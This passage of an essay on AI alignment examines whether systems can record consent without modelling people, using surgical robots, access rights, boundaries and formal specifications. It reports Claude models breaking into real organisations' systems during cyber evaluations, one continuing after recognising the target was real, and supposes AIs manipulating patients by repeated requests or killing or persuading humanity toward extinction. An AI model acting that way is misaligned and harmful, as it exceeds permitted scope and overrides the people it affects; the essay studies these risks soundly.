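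Even so, he was pessimistic. He suggested that with twenty years of serious effort, researchers might learn to tell a superintelligent system's thoughts about physics from its thoughts about humans, but he saw no hope of telling a system that was trying to manipulate its overseer from one that was modelling the overseer for legitimate reasons. He gave moderate probability to the claim that systems without human models are significantly easier to align, and a small but non-negligible probability to the claim that they could be enough to save the world.

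Shah preferred to think of human modelling as a scale from 0 to 10, and he held that a system's position depends mainly on its task. A system trained to do physics would learn little about people, even if people supplied the feedback, while one trained for sales and marketing would learn a lot. During the conversation he accepted that feedback on how a system reasons, rather than on its results, brings in more information about people. Using numbers he admitted were made up, he guessed that it might multiply the information about people in a physics system by ten and add about 1% to that in a marketing system.

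Shah still favoured human oversight. If a system never learns about people, its designers give up much of what people could teach it about good reasoning, and its methods may be alien and hard to follow. He thought a science-only system might be the safer choice at somewhat above human ability, but he was more afraid of it at far higher levels. A very capable system pursuing resources would have a reason to learn about people and could do so quickly. He thought a plan based on iterated amplification, which trains AI on the work of people who have AI assistants, was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed.

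Garrabrant answered that the two approaches carry different kinds of risk, so researchers should work on both. Shah became slightly more interested in avoiding human models but said he still would not put resources into it. His later work is consistent with that. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, calls human oversight critical for keeping AI safe and aligned with human values.

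Garrabrant's newer reason is a bigger problem for consent than the original list of hazards. A signature checker may be unable to manipulate anyone, but a robot that uses it to plan surgery has to represent whether a person agreed. Overseers could then no longer treat every representation of a person as a warning sign. They would have to distinguish permitted thoughts about patients from forbidden ones, which he considered nearly hopeless.

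A surgical robot also combines tasks from both ends of Shah's scale. Cutting tissue is closer to physics, while explaining an operation to a nervous patient and asking her to sign a consent form is closer to sales. To follow Garrabrant's advice, a designer could separate the two tasks and check for modelling of people only in the part that plans the cuts. That part would still need input on whether it has permission to begin.

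## Recording permission without modelling minds

A robot that plans surgical cuts could check one database entry to learn whether it may begin. The entry would be a permission record, an observable sign of consent such as a signature, a spoken yes or an access right. The robot would operate if the entry is present and wait otherwise. This test seems to avoid both halves of the dilemma, because it registers consent without modelling what the patient believes or wants.

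### Access rights

Computers have handled permission this way for decades. An operating system keeps a table of what each user may do with each file. If M(s, o) is the set of actions that user s may perform on object o, the system carries out an action a only when

a ∈ M(s, o).

Suppose a hospital gives nurses permission to read a patient's chart and surgeons permission to read and change it. If a nurse types a command to change a dose, the computer returns an error message, but the same command from a surgeon changes the dose. The computer can apply these permissions without any information about why the hospital chose them.

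Authorisation also separates a security test from an intrusion. A company may hire a specialist to break into its network and report the weaknesses. The specialist types the same commands a criminal would, and the machines respond the same way. The difference is a contract that lists the systems the specialist may attack, and a program could check a target's address against that list.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows what can happen without a record of what is permitted. In the tests it describes, the company's Claude models had to break into simulated targets. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access, and the instructions did not limit where they could look. In 6 of the 141,006 runs that the company reviewed, models broke into the real systems of three organisations,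 mostly mistaking them for part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks that clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet.

This supports permission records, since the models lacked a list of permissions rather than a theory of what the owners wanted. But one model recognised that its target was real and carried on, so the list must also be enforced. The victims' own access rules failed too, because some of their machines had weak passwords or no passwords and accepted requests that the owners had never agreed to. A machine can therefore grant access without its owner's permission.

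### Boundaries around persons

Files have recorded owners, but there is no such natural record for bodies. One line of research tries to define persons by their boundaries in the world-model and to count crossings as violations. David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes as davidad, adopted the mathematics from the AI researcher Andrew Critch for a plan to make powerful AI safe. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Lakin and davidad (2024) agree that locating and protecting the important boundaries, mainly those around humans, would achieve much of what safety should mean. Clean air and water, among other things, would need separate rules.

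One tool for finding boundaries is the Markov blanket, a set of variables that screens off the inside of a thing from its surroundings. Let V be the inside of a patient's body, B her skin and senses, and E everything else. In a simplified version, her boundary stays intact from one moment to the next if

P(Vₜ₊₁ | Vₜ, Bₜ, Eₜ) = P(Vₜ₊₁ | Vₜ, Bₜ).

The test is that, once we know the state of a patient's body and its boundary, her surroundings don't help us predict what happens inside her. Cold air passes because it affects her body through her skin, but a surgeon's blade fails because the movement of the surgeon's hand helps predict what happens to the tissue underneath. A system could apply the test without any information about what the patient wants.

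Dalrymple's reason for thinking that such a simple rule might be enough is his deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" means concerned with what is required or forbidden). He stated it in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), a draft that he now considers largely outdated. It concerns finite trajectories, which are courses of events over a limited time in a world-model that only describes and predicts. According to the hypothesis, there is a set of features of these trajectories that humans can understand, each taking a value of zero or less, and the set meets two conditions:

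1. We can be reasonably confident that if all the features are near 0, existential safety is highly probable.
2. Bringing all the features to 0 is feasible with high probability, using scientifically accessible technologies.

A feature might be the negative of the number of boundary crossings, so that three crossings score −3. Existential safety is about the survival of humanity, so the features need not capture the rest of morality. Dalrymple was looking for a property that requires more than not killing everyone, but less than everything people would endorse on ideal reflection. The first condition could therefore hold even if the features misclassified every surgical operation.

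The misclassified operations would still matter to patients. In Dalrymple's own example, a tumour growing inside the boundary doesn't count as a violation, but the operation to remove it does. A patient may consent to surgery, but neither the patient nor the surgeon could stop an overzealous protector of boundaries from blocking it. When a critic raised the case of surgery in an online discussion of boundaries, a defender answered that there is no conflict if the patient has consented, but added that consent does not always cancel a violation.

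That answer is sensible, but the equation has no term for consent. A system that applied the equation would need another rule to separate permitted crossings from the rest. Critch's idea of "boundary protocols", procedures that agents could follow to cooperate safely, is meant to fill this gap. Dalrymple thought the idea would be strictly better than his own if it worked, but he did not see how to supply the mathematical details.

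Whether a system can record permission without modelling people depends on what its protocol accepts as permission. If a signature is enough, the system needs to represent little more than the outline of a body and a mark on a form. If consent also has to be valid, the protocol must deal with lies, threats and misunderstandings. The equation doesn't help with these because words reach the patient through her ears, which are part of the boundary. If a man makes her sign by threatening her child, his threat doesn't count as crossing the boundary, and her signature then permits the incision.

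Giving the system a very detailed model of the patient creates a different problem. Lakin remarks that other agents are sovereign from an observer's perspective only to the extent that the observer lacks information about their internal state. He says the boundaries abstraction fails if the observer has a high-resolution brain scan and can simulate it. A system that could predict the patient's response to every possible sentence could choose the ones that led to a yes. Dalrymple suggests using boundaries to identify humans and then treating them as players in a cooperative game, even if the system could predict them like characters in a computer program. He says he has not thought much about this.

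### Repairing the record

A permission record can exist even when there is no valid consent. Designers can often reduce this problem by adding another record, without making the system represent anyone's thoughts.

Forgery is the easiest problem to handle. A patient could sign with a secret digital key stored on a card. Anyone can check the signature against a matching public key, but forging one without the secret key is practically impossible. The check shows only that somebody used the card, possibly a thief, so a hospital might also ask for a fingerprint.

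Withdrawal requires the system to check at the right time. If a robot reads the form at 9:00 and the patient changes her mind at 9:20, a robot that never looks again will carry on. Programmers know this fault as a gap between the time of check and the time of use. A designer can rule it out with a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time:

□(cut → (¬withdrawn S signed)).

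Here □ means "at every moment" and S means "since". Whenever the robot is cutting, the patient must have signed at some point and not withdrawn since. The formula refers to three events and no beliefs. However, some part of the system must still recognise that a frightened patient who says "wait, please" is withdrawing. A stop button would avoid the need to interpret speech, as long as she could reach it. If she changes her mind silently, no record will show it.

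A system can also detect some lies without modelling the person who believes them. If a surgeon tells a patient that he has performed an operation forty times, the system could compare a recording of his claim with the hospital's register. Misunderstanding is harder to detect, because the patient may misunderstand even if the surgeon told the truth. The hospital could ask her five questions about the risks before she signs and record her score. The system would need only that score, although whoever wrote the questions would have to know what patients tend to misunderstand.

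Coercion is the worst case for permission records. A threatened patient may sign with her own key, answer all five questions correctly and never withdraw. Staff could see her alone, impose a waiting period or give her a duress code (a second PIN that seems to work normally but raises an alarm). These measures help only if she dares to use them. If her husband threatened her at home and she believes he will find out if she does, her record will look the same as a willing patient's.

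All these repairs leave the modelling of people to the humans who design the procedure. That reduces the risk that the robot will use such a model to manipulate a patient. The procedure is still not value-neutral, because somebody has to decide how long the waiting period should be and whether four correct answers out of five are enough.

### Asking until the answer is yes

The repairs also assume that the pressure comes from someone other than the system. Suppose instead that a robot earns a reward for each operation and may operate only on patients who have signed. Take a patient who would refuse after a fair explanation but has a 10% chance of giving in each time the robot asks. The probability that she has signed after n requests is

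1 − 0.9ⁿ,

which is about 52% after seven requests and 88% after twenty. Nobody has forged her signature, lied to her or threatened her.

The designer could limit the robot to two requests and make it store every refusal. The robot would then gain by making each request harder to refuse, perhaps by asking late at night or mentioning how many people are waiting for the bed. Each new rule blocks only a kind of pressure that the designer has thought of.

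A general rule against undue pressure would be better, but it is hard to write. D’Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, assumes that any moral view permits rational persuasion in good faith. He doubts that anyone can draw a principled line between persuasion that relies on great rhetorical skill and psychological insight and manipulation that seems wrong. A superhumanly persuasive AI might not need to deceive anybody, and it is unclear how much pressure amounts to a moral violation. The permission record is therefore least trustworthy when a very capable system both asks for consent and benefits from it. A hospital could separate these roles by having a nurse with a fixed salary obtain consent, and by giving the robot no way to communicate with patients before they decide.

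### Whose permission counts

Whoever fills in a table of rights must have the authority to do so. On a computer, this is usually the owner or an administrator. A list of permitted targets is valid only if the people entitled to give permission have given it. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed, no instruction from the company could have authorised the attacks, because the machines belonged to other organisations.

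Permission for surgery normally comes from the patient, but a designer has to decide who may answer for a baby or an unconscious patient. A commenter on the dialogue between Lakin and davidad lists harder cases. The commenter asks when a foetus or baby gets its own boundary, and whether euthanasia is always a violation if bodily boundaries depend on the continuation of life. They also ask how much of a toxin one person may give another before it counts as a violation, given that everyone breathes out carbon dioxide and many people serve alcohol. The commenter adds that the boundaries of property and towns vary with local law and custom.

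No physical measurement answers these questions. The commenter saw an advantage in letting designers choose some boundaries, because they could choose ones that the law already protects. This would make the system easier to deploy but would also copy the law's mistakes, such as the marital exemption that Westen describes. Dalrymple mainly expects people to help create the categories in the world-model, so the value judgement would come from those people before the system checked a record.

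### People who cannot be asked

Future people are an extreme case, since nobody can ask them anything before they exist. D'Alessandro uses them to argue that a rule based on consent can itself be dangerous. He considers an argument that some philosophers defend, which runs roughly as follows.

1. It is wrong to impose serious harm on someone without that person's consent.
2. Creating a person causes that person serious harms, since lives contain suffering.
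3. Nobody can consent to being created.
4. So there are strong moral reasons against having children, while remaining childless violates nobody's rights.

How an AI that accepted this conclusion would act depends on how it treated violations. If it tried to minimise the number of violations it would ever commit, and expected people to use it to help create vast numbers of new people, it might kill or disable everyone now alive to prevent this. An AI that could not commit a violation even to prevent a larger number might try persuasion instead. It would need to convince only a small group of leaders who could persuade or coerce the rest.

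People's refusal might not protect them from a contractualist AI. Contractualism, the family of moral theories that D'Alessandro has in mind here, bases right and wrong on principles that people could not reasonably reject, and an AI that was certain of its principles might dismiss human objections as irrational. If it persuaded people to accept extinction, humanity would die out voluntarily, and contractualists may have no clear objection to that. D'Alessandro still considers this a catastrophe, and compares it to suicides influenced by mental illness or social pressure.

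Adding an absolute ban on killing would not easily solve the problem. Almost any action has some chance of causing a death, so a ban on all such actions would leave the AI unable to act. The designer could instead prohibit actions whose risk exceeds some threshold. But if every available action exceeded it, the threshold would give the AI no reason to prefer one that killed a thousand people to one that killed everybody.

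The argument raises a serious concern about general-purpose systems that draw new conclusions from moral principles. It has much less force against a surgical robot whose only rule is not to cut without a current permission record. That rule does not mention births, and the robot can always obey it by doing nothing. A system that tried to minimise boundary crossings worldwide would be more worrying, because a world without people contains no human boundaries to cross. Dalrymple's draft would score the system for an initial period only on the difference its own actions made to the features. The system would then lose nothing for crossings that would have happened anyway. But unless the designers gave no credit for prevention, it could still gain by preventing those crossings, because that is also a difference its actions make.

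### Safety specifications in 2026

Dalrymple's ideas led to Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency. He is now its technical advisor, and Nora Ammann directs it, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The programme develops tools for proving mathematically that software and control systems meet a specification. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, describes specifications as probabilistic claims in temporal logic and as comparisons with doing nothing. One such comparison could be written

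P(harm | the system acts) − P(harm | the system does nothing) ≤ ε,

where ε is the largest increase in risk that people are willing to accept.

The surgical formula above is a simple specification of the first type, without the probabilities. If the model of the robot and the hospital is accurate, a proof could establish that the robot never cuts without a current signature, but not that the signature expresses valid consent or that the designers have defined "harm" correctly. Ammann recognises that as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and their assumptions, which people must then audit. The thesis treats acceptable risk as a question for those affected, and proposes research on how they could deliberate and how to combine their preferences. It aims for specifications close to what "affected publics would endorse on reflection". This approach takes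 human values as an explicit input and does not use boundaries around persons.

The programme has also moved towards problems where permission records work well. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI models had improved faster than he expected, which made it less useful to train specialised ones. His leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections in power grids, water systems and air traffic control. A firewall allows or blocks connections, so its designers can state much of what they want as a list of who may connect to what.

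Scientist AI, a design from the research organisation LawZero, takes almost the opposite approach and does model people. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates the probability that statements are true, including statements about people. Its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers, which should remove any incentive to manipulate people. It would store most of what people say as "communication acts", with the speaker and the date, and treat the truth of what they say as a separate unknown. The data would therefore record that a patient signed a consent form. Whether she understood the risks would be another statement, to which the predictor could assign a probability of, say, 0.7. This distinguishes a record of permission from valid consent, but only by modelling the patient's mind. The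 paper sets out requirements for sorting the data in this way but does not provide a finished algorithm.

The predictor can also act as a guardrail. It estimates the probability of a harmful event if the system goes ahead and if it abstains, and blocks the action if the log-odds of harm rise by more than a threshold α. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). If operating raises the probability of a nonconsensual operation from 1% to 4%, the log-odds rise by

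ln(0.04/0.96) − ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ 1.4,

so a guardrail with α = 1 would block the operation. The predictor does not decide that a nonconsensual operation is harmful. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that the designers mark which outcomes count as harmful, and that the predictor can estimate whether an action would violate a moral principle without caring about the principle.

*AI Safety* (2026) recommends surrounding such a predictor with independent verification and operational controls, and consent is a case where these would be needed. The safety proof by Bengio and colleagues covers harms that occur only if the predictor underestimates danger in a coordinated way across many questions, but not harms from uncoordinated mistakes. A single mistake about a consent form could lead to a patient undergoing an operation she never agreed to.
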